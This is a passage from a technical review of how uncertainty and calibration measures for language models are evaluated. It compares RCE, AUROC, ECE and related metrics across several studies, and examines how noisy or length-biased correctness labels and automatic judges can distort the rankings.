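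The uncertainty measures were the negative log-likelihood ("likelihood" below), semantic entropy, and three measures calculated from the similarity of sampled answers. The first of these three is one minus the average similarity ("dissimilarity" below). The second, EigV, roughly counts the different meanings among the samples. The third, eccentricity, measures how far the samples spread from their common centre. The GPT-3.5 experiments also included stated confidence, obtained by showing the model its own answer and asking for a percentage.

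### Why the cut-off changes the best measure

The first argument for RCE was that the ranking of measures by AUROC changed with the Rouge-L cut-off. On GPT-3.5's trivia answers, likelihood had a lower AUROC than the other measures at cut-offs below 0.2 and a higher one at cut-offs above 0.8.

One of the paper's example questions suggests why the correctness cut-off can affect how uncertainty measures compare. Asked what provoked the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, GPT-3.5 answered "A soccer match", and the reference answer was "a football match". Two of the three words match, giving a Rouge-L score of 0.67, so the answer counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.2 but incorrect at 0.8. Its uncertainty was at the 71st percentile by likelihood and the 54th by semantic entropy. A strict cut-off favours measures that are sensitive to wording, such as likelihood, while a loose one favours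 measures that ignore wording.

The choice of cut-off affects results more on Meadow, where the model generates titles, than on trivia questions. Most trivia answers have a grade near 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off reclassifies few of them. But a generated title usually shares some words with the real one, so many titles have grades in the middle, and moving the cut-off changes whether they count as right or wrong. Huang and colleagues found the same instability in the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is one minus AURC.

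### Which measures had the lowest RCE

These are the RCEs with Rouge-L grading. With 20 bins, a score unrelated to quality would average about 0.35.

| Model and questions | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Dissimilarity | Eccentricity | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.151 | 0.487 |
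| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5, Meadow | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.278 | 0.289 |
| Llama-2 chat, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.141 | not tested |
| Llama-2 chat, Natural Questions | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.198 | not tested |
| Llama-2 chat, SQuAD | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.239 | not tested |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.305 | not tested |
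| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.058 | 0.297 | not tested |
| Llama-2, SQuAD | 0.187 | 0.332 | 0.139 | 0.359 | not tested |

Likelihood has the lowest RCE in every GPT-3.5 row. For the original Llama-2, dissimilarity has the lowest RCE of these measures on all three datasets, and likelihood does badly on TriviaQA, where it did best for the other two models. Answer length may be part of the reason, because likelihood falls as an answer gets longer, and a model without instruction tuning often keeps writing after it has answered. The likelihoods in the table are not corrected for length.

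Eccentricity has a high RCE throughout, probably in part because of ties. Nearly all of about fifty example trivia questions have the same eccentricity percentile, 0.999, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Temperature, the setting that controls how much sampled answers vary, also affects the comparison. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 on TriviaQA, the RCE of dissimilarity fell from 0.210 to 0.059, while that of semantic entropy rose from 0.050 to 0.104, so semantic entropy did better only at the lower temperature. The RCE of likelihood hardly changed (0.041 to 0.034). At low temperatures more of the samples are identical, so more questions tie on dissimilarity, which would explain why it improved at the higher temperature.

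To combine results from different settings, Huang and colleagues ranked the measures in each test and averaged the ranks. For Llama-2 chat on TriviaQA, likelihood had an average rank of 1.04, where 1 is best. They then tested whether the differences in rank were statistically significant. This significance test treats the bootstrap samples as separate trials, although they all come from the same questions, so it probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

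### RCE removes the cut-off but not the choice of grading

Huang and colleagues describe their results as robust to how answers are graded. As support, they give likelihood's RCE for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA as 0.065, 0.054, 0.037 and 0.039 under BERT similarity, METEOR, Rouge-L and Rouge-1. In their full results, those figures are for SQuAD. The TriviaQA figures are 0.039, 0.146, 0.038 and 0.039, so the RCE under METEOR is nearly four times as high as under the others. Grading with METEOR also moves semantic entropy from second place among the six measures to last, with an RCE of 0.209.

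METEOR's formula probably explains this. It penalises matches broken into short runs of words, and in the standard version a one-word match always gets the full penalty. An exactly right one-word answer such as "Bruce" therefore scores 0.5, while "Roberta Flack" scores 0.94. Short answers also tend to have the highest likelihood, so some of GPT-3.5's most confident correct answers end up in the middle of the quality scale.

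The effect is larger for Llama-2 on SQuAD. With METEOR grading, likelihood had an RCE of 0.419 for the original model and 0.063 for the chat version. The apparent benefit of instruction tuning is much smaller with BERT similarity, where the figures are 0.072 and 0.048. An RCE of 0.419 is also higher than a useless score would usually get, so likelier answers probably got lower grades over much of the range. METEOR gives far more weight to covering the reference than to being brief, so a long answer that contains the reference loses little, while likelihood favours short answers. The two could easily rank answers in opposite orders for a model that writes too much.

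As Huang and colleagues intended, no RCE result depends on a cut-off. But the order of measures by RCE may change with the grading function. Reporting RCE under at least two grading functions would show whether it does.

### Do ties explain the worst result?

If GPT-3.5 gave nearly every answer the same percentage, the resulting ties would explain the RCE of 0.487 for stated confidence on Natural Questions, since fully tied scores get an estimate of 0.50. Ties would also explain the 0.452 under METEOR grading. If one of the 20 bins had lower confidence and lower quality than the rest, and the other 19 were tied, the estimate would be 0.45.

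Ties could also produce the 0.181 on TriviaQA. If the twelve most confident bins were tied and the other eight were in the correct order, the result would be 0.17. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but counting how often the model stated each percentage would settle it. Without that count, 0.487 is weak evidence that stated confidence puts answers in the wrong order and better evidence that it barely orders them.

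### Recalibration by binning

Histogram binning lowered the RCE of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy in all 24 combinations of question set, grading method and temperature that Huang and colleagues report. The largest drops were on TriviaQA with METEOR, including one from 0.209 to 0.047 at a temperature of 1.0. On Meadow with BERT similarity, RCE fell from 0.177 to 0.083.

Huang and colleagues kept the data for fitting the correction separate from the test data, except that they took the bin edges from the uncertainty values of the test half. This is a minor flaw because the correction used no test grades, but someone using the method on new answers would have to set the edges in advance.

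Binning alone also can't explain the drop on TriviaQA. After the correction, each bin's score is its average grade in the first half, so a low RCE means that the bins have nearly the same order in the second half. For a measure unrelated to quality, the two orders would be independent and RCE would still average about 0.35. Semantic entropy therefore carried information about METEOR grades, but grades did not fall steadily as entropy rose. Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC after binning, so it is unknown how much information is lost by merging answers within each bin.

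### A benchmark for graded text

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues published the LM-Polygraph benchmark in March 2025, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. It covers a wider range of tasks, with eleven in question answering, translation, summarization and fact-checking. For fact-checking, they score individual claims within a longer text, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They point out that measures based on repeated sampling don't work for single claims, because a new sample may leave the claim out.

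LM-Polygraph measures selective prediction with the prediction rejection ratio. The evaluator removes answers from the most to the least uncertain and calculates the average quality of those that remain at each step. With $A$ for the area under the resulting curve,

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If random removal gives an area of 0.60, ideal removal 0.80 and the tested score 0.70, the ratio is 0.5. Like RCE, the ratio works with graded quality and scores in any range, but unlike RCE, it is higher the more quality improves when the system abstains. It is therefore near 0 for a score like Score B, which has an RCE of 0 although average quality barely differs between its most and least certain answers.

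The benchmark also tests ways to turn raw uncertainty into a readable confidence between 0 and 1. One method replaces each uncertainty value with the average quality of labelled answers in its bin, which is essentially the correction that Huang and colleagues used. This can change how answers are ranked, which Vashurin and colleagues consider a drawback and Huang and colleagues consider a reason to recommend the method. Changing the ranking helps if the original was wrong, but does harm if the labelled sample is too small to determine that. The method also extends calibration to graded text, because the confidence can be compared directly with the average quality of the answers that receive it.

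### Scientific questions and the limits of ECE

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used two experiments to study the calibration of open-weight models on science and mathematics questions.

In the first experiment, up to 20 models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the probability of that letter served as confidence. Instruction tuning made ECE worse in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, a pattern the paper calls polarization. Mistral's models were an exception. Among models trained to reason before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral showed the same polarization, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not.

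Müller and colleagues warn against judging such scores by ECE alone, so they print a calibration plot next to each ECE. If confidence is always close to 1, ECE roughly equals the error rate. A model that gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard questions right would then have an ECE of about 0.05 on the easy ones and 0.50 on the hard ones, although its confidence is equally uninformative on both. This probably partly explains why they found a higher ECE on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on questions that mainly test recall.

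Müller and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that a polarized score can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Suppose every right answer has confidence 0.9999 and every wrong one 0.999. A plot with equal-width bins would show a single point at the top, but AUROC would be 1. Only a measure that uses the order of the scores can distinguish this case from a real loss of information. They report AUROC values but don't use them to judge the methods.

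The second experiment used longer answers, with 12 models, 250 questions from each of eight sets and ten samples per prompt, for a total of 685,000 responses. Müller and colleagues compared four confidence scores:

- Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and was unrelated to accuracy for instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions.
- P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct, was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right.
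- Claim-conditioned probability multiplies a confidence value for every token, so it was close to 0 for nearly all long answers. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give 0.00004.
- Answer consistency, the share of samples that agree with a given answer, was well calibrated across models and question sets.

The third result shows the limits of calibration as a test, because a score squeezed towards 0 can still order answers well. Taking the score's logarithm would spread it out without changing the order. Müller and colleagues excluded perplexity, which is likelihood adjusted for length, and many other measures because their values aren't limited to the range 0 to 1. They could have assessed these measures with RCE, AUROC or the prediction rejection ratio.

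The success of answer consistency on multiple-choice questions also needs a qualification, because the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. If a model judges an option correct in eight of ten samples and incorrect in two, the evaluation counts eight judgements with high consistency and two with low. Only one of the two judgements can be right, so the lower part of the calibration plot largely mirrors the upper part. A deployed system would return only the majority judgement. Consistency was also well calibrated on the arithmetic questions, which aren't limited to two outcomes.

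### Stated confidence and agreement in reasoning models

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) studied ranking rather than calibration and reached a different conclusion about stated confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 17 tasks. They drew ten samples per question and used them to simulate results with up to eight samples. They took the answer that most samples gave. Its agreement score is the share of samples that gave it, its stated confidence is the average over those samples, and its combined score is the mean of the two.

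| AUROC | Mathematics | Other sciences and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

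Two samples with the combined score beat eight samples with either score alone in all three groups of subjects. Ties explain much of this. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1. If the samples agree on a share $r$ of right answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - w)$$

The 0.666 for the sciences therefore means that two samples agreed 33 percentage points more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Agreement alone cannot rank two answers if the samples agree on both or differ on both, so the combined score ranks these by stated confidence. An answer on which the samples agree ranks above one on which they differ unless its stated confidence is at least 0.5 lower, so agreement decides most of these comparisons.

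Stated confidence did better than agreement on average, but not on every task. In law, its AUROC with eight samples was 0.594, compared with 0.668 for agreement. Agreement also did better on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, by 0.900 to 0.817, but that task has only 60 problems, so its error bars are wide. The majority answer can change as samples are added, so some of the improvement from two samples to eight may come from different answers rather than better scores.

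Del and colleagues chose AUROC because models often state confidence on the wrong scale and because agreement can take only a few values. Their results differ from those of Müller and colleagues, although both studies include gpt-oss-20b and GPQA. The two sets of results are compatible because stated confidence can be far too high, at 95% for example, and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The prompts also differed, since Del and colleagues asked the models to reflect on their certainty. Agreement among ten samples is probably the better choice for showing users a probability. Stated confidence, preferably combined with a second sample, can be used when the only goal is to decide which answers to check.

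### Sixteen scores on seven measures

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, put ranking and calibration side by side. They applied 16 uncertainty methods to models that answered without writing out their reasoning, and calculated seven measures for each. The models were small versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, plus the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Five of the methods gave these results for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA:

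| Score | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.535 | 0.485 | 0.393 |
| Likelihood | 0.847 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.401 |
| Dissimilarity | 0.757 | 0.378 | 0.343 | 0.501 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.512 | 0.453 | 0.520 |
| Eccentricity | 0.338 | 0.222 | 0.296 | 0.793 |

P(True) has the best AUROC of all 16 methods and the worst ECE of these five. Eccentricity has nearly the best ECE of the five, but it ranks a right answer below a wrong one about two thirds of the time. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would choose eccentricity over P(True), and the system would then accept mostly wrong answers first. An order-preserving correction fitted on labelled answers could repair much of P(True)'s calibration, but it would not change the order in which eccentricity ranks answers. Eccentricity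 also had an AUROC well below 0.5 on TriviaQA for the other three small models, which suggests that its sign may have been reversed in the calculation.

The best method changed with the model, as it had in the 2024 tests. Likelihood beat dissimilarity for Qwen3-4B, but for Llama-3.2-3B its AUROC was only 0.597, against 0.836 for dissimilarity. In both studies, one using RCE and the other AUROC, likelihood was excellent for some models and poor for others. The best method also changed with the task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, BSDetector had the highest AUROC for Qwen3-4B, at 0.757. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's assessment of its own answer.

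Ou and colleagues conclude that dissimilarity and EigV are the best methods overall because they have the best average rank across the seven measures for the Qwen3 and Llama models. That average is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears, for three reasons.

Two of the seven measures are complements of each other: the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is one of the ranking measures, and AURC, the only coverage measure. They add up to almost exactly 1 in every row, so the average counts the same property twice.

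Some of the methods also seem to have been scored on different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results for most methods imply that Qwen3-4B was right only about 4% of the time. At accuracy $a$, the lowest possible AURC is $(1-a) + a\ln a$, which is 0.83 at 4% and 0.80 at 5%. The reported AURC is 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.61 for P(True). No ordering of the same answers could produce values that low, so these two methods must have been scored on a more accurate set.

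Finally, the two winning methods have the same Brier score on TriviaQA, 0.1718, with the same margin of error, for both Llama models. Two models of different accuracy are unlikely to produce four identical results, so this is probably a copying error. The error may have favored the winning methods, since 0.1718 is by far the best Brier score for the smaller model on that task.

### What carries over to newer models

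All these studies appeared before the second half of 2026, so they don't cover models released since then, and their absolute values may already be out of date. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which scores the balance of hedging and checking in a model's written reasoning, reports an AUROC of 0.775 for Qwen3-4B and 0.841 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Differences other than size may explain part of that rise, and one of the baseline methods improved less steadily.

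The best uncertainty score for one model may not be the best for another. On the same trivia questions, likelihood was one of the worst scores for Llama-2 but the best for its chat version, which differs only in fine-tuning. A team that wants to use an uncertainty score with a current model therefore needs to test it on that model, with the prompt and sampling temperature the team will use.

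## Audits of the labels that decide which answers are correct

AUROC, ECE, AURC and RCE all compare a score with a correctness label. For free text, that label usually comes from word overlap with a reference answer, a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or another language model's judgment. All three methods make mistakes. With word overlap, "1 October 1989" scores two thirds when the right date is "1 October 1998", while "the Big Apple" scores zero when the reference is "New York City".

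Evaluators seldom check how often automatic labels are wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that relied on automatic labels, only 14 compared them with human judgements.

### Random errors and shared errors

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are linked to the score under test. Errors are random if the labelling method is equally likely to misjudge a right answer whatever its confidence, and likewise for wrong answers. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived the AUROC that an evaluator would then measure. Their formula simplifies to

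$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a + b - 1)$$

Random errors therefore shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. If half the answers are right and 10% of the labels flip, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9 and the factor is 0.8. A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and 0.70 becomes 0.66. The better score stays higher, but the smaller gap is harder to detect in a sample.

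*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, $A(1-2p)+p$, where $p$ is the chance that a label flips. It matches the formula above only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 90% of answers are right and 10% of labels flip, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. An AUROC of 0.80 then falls to 0.65, but the simpler formula gives 0.74.

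Shared errors can change the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are right. The labelling method rejects 10 right answers that are long and accepts 10 wrong ones that are short, so 10% of its labels are wrong. Of the 100 answers it labels right, 60 are short, compared with 40 of the 100 it labels wrong. A score that simply prefers short answers now looks informative:

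| Score | True AUROC | AUROC with 10% random errors | AUROC with 10% errors linked to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever their length | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| High for short answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| High for long answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The useless preference for short answers overtakes the useful score. More data would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong order.

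### Response length as a shared bias

Santilli and colleagues found this kind of error in common benchmarks. They tested eight uncertainty measures with seven correctness functions, using four small language models and four question sets. They asked the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, whereas the reference answers in such question sets are mostly one or two words long.

Rouge-L handles this mismatch badly in its usual form, F1. F1 combines recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer, with precision, the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is one word and a right answer of $L$ words contains it, recall is 1, precision is $1/L$ and

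$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2}{L+1}$$

"Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. A cut-off of 0.5 rejects every right answer longer than three words, while a cut-off of 0.1 accepts right answers of up to 19 words.

Likelihood also favours short answers, and this can affect entropy measures calculated from likelihoods. Santilli and colleagues found that several measures correlated significantly with length, some positively and some negatively.

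One study tested which correctness functions to trust by comparing them with human labels for 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, each judged by four people. The annotators decided only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, ignoring what they knew about the subject. The two functions that agreed with them best were Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to judge the answers, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. Rouge-L recall came next, with a cut-off that required the whole reference to appear in the answer. Several other functions agreed poorly with the annotators, and some cut-offs gave nearly every answer the same label.

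The researchers then added two baselines that used only the number of tokens or characters in an answer. These were competitive with real uncertainty measures when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from judging models. This is good evidence that the older labeling methods favor short answers because they are short. Rouge-L recall avoids this bias because extra words don't lower the score, but a model can raise its score by listing several possible answers.

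However, length is sometimes useful. When Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 measures using the average over several judging models, answer length finished in the top three 31% of the time, compared with the 21% expected by chance. Models may write more when they are unsure, or the judges may share a milder bias towards short answers. Human labels for a sample of long and short answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

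Judges can introduce other errors that the confidence measure shares. If one model both states its confidence and judges the answers, it may repeat the same misconception in both roles. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that writing style could affect both stated confidence and a judge's verdict. A classifier trained to predict correctness is especially vulnerable to shared errors, because it can learn the mistakes in its training labels and then score well on test labels that contain the same mistakes.

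### Choosing the label that flatters a method

An evaluator who can choose among many correctness functions can make a weak measure look strong. Ielanskyi and colleagues demonstrated this by picking the most favourable function for each measure in turn:

| Measure | Share of top-three finishes, average of judges | Share with the most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (likelihood adjusted for length) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
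| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Likelihood of the most probable answer found | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |

A researcher doesn't need to intend this. Trying several reasonable labels and reporting the clearest result would have a similar effect.

Their main remedy is to use several judging models and prompts, calculate AUROC separately for each, and average the results. A single judge's verdict may change with the prompt or on a second run. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance reached 0.04, as large as many differences between measures. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further gain. Averaging reduces variation between judges but cannot remove an error they all make.

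Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need no judge. Some use programming problems with automatic tests, or writing tasks whose rules a program can check. Others check whether uncertainty is higher for unanswerable questions, or whether it rises as the evaluator shuffles more words in the passage that contains the answer. Rising uncertainty in the shuffling test is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a measure can find mistakes on ordinary questions.

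The results are combined using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each comparison of two measures on one combination of model and dataset counts as a game, and the measure with the better result wins. A measure rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. This allows comparisons between measures tested on only partly overlapping tasks, but the size of each win doesn't count, so a lead of 0.001 in AUROC is worth as much as a lead of 0.1. No measure was best on every type of task.

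### Two kinds of judge error

Ilia and Aziz examined how wrong labels affect individual uncertainty measures. They collected human labels for four models' answers to three sets of 100 questions, then compared seven measures under human and automatic labels. They classed each automatic judge as good if its F1 score against the human labels was above 0.7, poor if it was below 0.3, and medium in between. The judges included methods such as exact matching and word overlap.

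Averaging their results over the twelve combinations of model and question set gives these AUROCs, where the best and worst measures are those that human labels rank first and last:

| Source of labels | Best measure | Worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good judges | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Medium judges (eleven combinations) | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Poor judges | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When poor judges label the answers, the worst confidence measure overtakes the best. Random labeling errors could lower the best measure's AUROC, but they couldn't raise the worst measure's from 0.58 to 0.70, so the poor judges' errors must be correlated with those of some measures.

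A judge can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and the effect of either error depends on the answer's confidence. Rejecting a right answer makes the measure look overconfident if the answer had high confidence, and better than it is if the answer had low confidence. Accepting a wrong answer has the opposite effects. A good measure gives most right answers high confidence and most wrong ones low confidence, so both errors usually make it look worse than it is.

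The effect varied widely. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the worst measure was the entropy of the exact wordings in ten samples. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 under human labels to an average of 0.96 under poor judges. Exact matching probably accounts for part of this, because it accepts only short answers, which are also the most likely to recur word for word. In all three combinations where a likelihood measure was best, its AUROC rose under poor judges, which again suggests that the measure and the judges favor the same wordings or lengths.

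These figures have wide margins of error. A judge that never accepts a wrong answer has an F1 below 0.3 only if it accepts fewer than 18% of the right ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right, such a judge accepts only about ten, and the AUROC depends on those few. Choosing the best and worst measures by their scores on only 100 answers also exaggerates the gap between them under human labels.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison of measures either. Judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 still differed in how closely they reproduced the human ranking of the measures. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking a judge by calculating AUROC for the measures being compared, once with the judge's labels and once with human labels. That seems right, because overall agreement doesn't show where in the confidence range the judge's errors fall.

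### RCE removes the cut-off but keeps the bias

RCE needs no cut-off for correctness, which removes the instability in the 2024 experiments. Random label errors also affect it less than they affect AUROC. If a labelling method accepts every right answer with probability $s$ and every wrong one with a lower probability $f$, a bin with accuracy $r$ has a measured accuracy of $f + (s-f)r$. The bins stay in the same order, so RCE as defined doesn't change. For Score A in the earlier five-bin example, random flips in 10% of labels would lower AUROC from 0.74 to 0.69 but leave RCE at 0.10. In a sample the advantage is smaller, because the bins' measured accuracies are closer together and chance puts more of the bins in the wrong order.

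RCE has no such protection from shared errors. Suppose every answer is right, every reference is one word, and answer lengths from 1 to 20 words are equally common. An uncertainty measure that only counts words then carries no information about correctness, and its RCE with true labels is 0.475. But the Rouge-L grade of an $L$-word answer is $2/(L+1)$, which falls with every additional word, so the measure's RCE under Rouge-L grades is a perfect 0.

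The 2024 finding that likelihood had the lowest RCE for GPT-3.5 under Rouge-L grading may come partly from answer length, since both likelihood and Rouge-L favour short answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because likelihood did badly for the original Llama-2 under the same grading. Calculating RCE for word count alone on the same answers would show how much of the result length could explain. Ilia and Aziz's survey includes two papers that report RCE, and it lists no human check of the labels for either.

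### SALT and tasks with exact answers

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid judges by generating problems whose complete answers a program can compute. They calculate that random errors in 10% of labels lower a perfect AUROC to 0.90 when right and wrong answers are equally common. Errors in the worst possible places could move an AUROC by up to 0.20.

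The SALT benchmark has six main tasks. Models multiply matrices, form Kronecker products (each entry of one matrix times the whole of another), predict what a Python function returns, deduce truth values in logic, translate DNA into its complementary bases, and list the words in a passage that belong to a category. A program compares each part of the answer with the correct part in the same position and marks it correct only if the two strings are identical. The parts can be small, such as one matrix entry, or whole lines, such as a matrix row.

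Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence was much better at ranking lines than at ranking small parts. When they compared small parts only within the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. A user could therefore often tell which lines to check first but would get little help in finding the wrong entry. ECE was similar for lines and small parts, so it would not have revealed the problem.

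The labels are free of judge error but depend on a rule about position. If a model omits the second word from a list, every later word counts as wrong because it is out of position, even if it belongs in the list. The model's confidence in those words may be reasonable. This could partly explain the weak ranking of small parts, especially since the gap between lines and small parts was larger for word lists than for DNA. Amit and colleagues also tried an alignment method that allows for omissions, and measured accuracy rose, particularly in logic. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake.

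The sum of token log-probabilities ranked answers best. It depends on length, as likelihood does, but an overlap measure can't be inflating its result here. Length may help predict whether an answer is correct in these tasks, since a longer number gives the model more digits to get wrong.

Reasoning improved accuracy but made the ranking worse. The paper's main text reports a 23.3% fall in AUROC, while an appendix reports a median fall of about 5% for models trained to reason, so the size of the effect is unclear. The ranking may get worse because a model has already worked out its result before it writes the final answer. Copying that result may then produce token probabilities near 1 whether it is right or wrong.

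### Testing whether confidence is coherent

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose testing whether a model's confidence scores could all come from one consistent set of probabilities. Some of their tests don't require correctness labels. The scores for all the different answers to a question should add up to 1, and rewording the question or an answer shouldn't change the scores.

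Other tests use two-step questions. Confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given that the first is right. It should also never exceed confidence in the second step when the question supplies the correct result of the first. Matta and colleagues keep calibration and AUROC as further tests of whether confidence is useful.

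They compared several scores for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, including stated confidence and agreement among 16 samples:

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between total confidence and 1 | 5.055 | 0 by construction |
| Average gap from the two-step product | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Questions where the full problem got higher confidence than its second step | 4.9% | 31.0% |
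| Average change when the question is reworded | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Stated confidence passes several coherence tests only because it is nearly always close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. Agreement does worse on these tests but is far more useful for finding mistakes. Coherence therefore isn't enough to make a score useful, and it is a poor basis for choosing between these two scores.

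Chance probably causes some of the 31% of violations. If the full question and its second step both had a true agreement rate of 0.7, the full question would still show higher agreement about 42% of the time with 16 samples of each. Matta and colleagues attribute the violations to the model, but repeating the test with far more samples would better test that claim.

The main experiments also used the same Qwen model to generate and judge the answers. That model judged the answers from nine other models too, so those runs don't rule out judge bias. Even the tests without correctness labels can depend on a judge to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

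### Does uncertainty have a ground truth?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the whole method of evaluation. Nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be about a particular question, so evaluators use correctness as a proxy. For open-ended text, they need a second proxy, such as a judge, to decide what is correct. Chen and colleagues argue that an error in the judge can undermine the entire evaluation.

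They add that most popular measures test whether a model is consistent with itself, and so miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. The measures also differ on which questions are most uncertain. For Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, only about 15% of the questions in the most uncertain tenth by semantic entropy were also in the most uncertain tenth by P(True), compared with the 10% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

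One counterargument is that uncertainty should describe a model's belief, even if the belief is false. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for research but argue that a safety system needs to separate right answers from wrong ones. They add that evaluators who report AUROC already expect uncertainty to track correctness.

Exact-answer tasks resolve only part of their objection. These tasks need no judge, and an evaluator can check calibration on groups of answers without knowing the true uncertainty of each one. But very different scores can be calibrated on the same answers, so the evaluator still has to decide how much to value discrimination.

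Chen and colleagues want every uncertainty measure to pass tests with exact answers, such as code and mathematics, before anyone applies it to open-ended text. This seems too strict as an absolute requirement, since different tasks favour different measures. Passing is also limited evidence that a measure will work on open-ended text. Amit and colleagues compared how SALT and other benchmarks rank confidence scores by AUROC. SALT's ranking using lines had a rank correlation of 0.68 with AIME's, but agreed only weakly with the ranking from MMLU-Pro's academic questions. A measure for open-ended text therefore still needs a test on such text, with people checking a sample of the labels. In Ilia and Aziz's experiments, 100 human labels per model and question set were enough to tell good judges from poor ones.

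## Comparing models whose accuracy differs

Even with perfect labels, a comparison between two models can mislead. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. If every answer has confidence $q$ and accuracy is $a$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{BS} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

The weaker model has an ECE of 0.35 and a Brier score of 0.36, while the stronger one has 0.05 and 0.09. The difference in ECE correctly reflects that a confidence of 0.95 is much closer to the stronger model's accuracy. But neither model's confidence helps identify which answers to trust, so the lower ECE is not evidence that the stronger model is better at judging its own answers.

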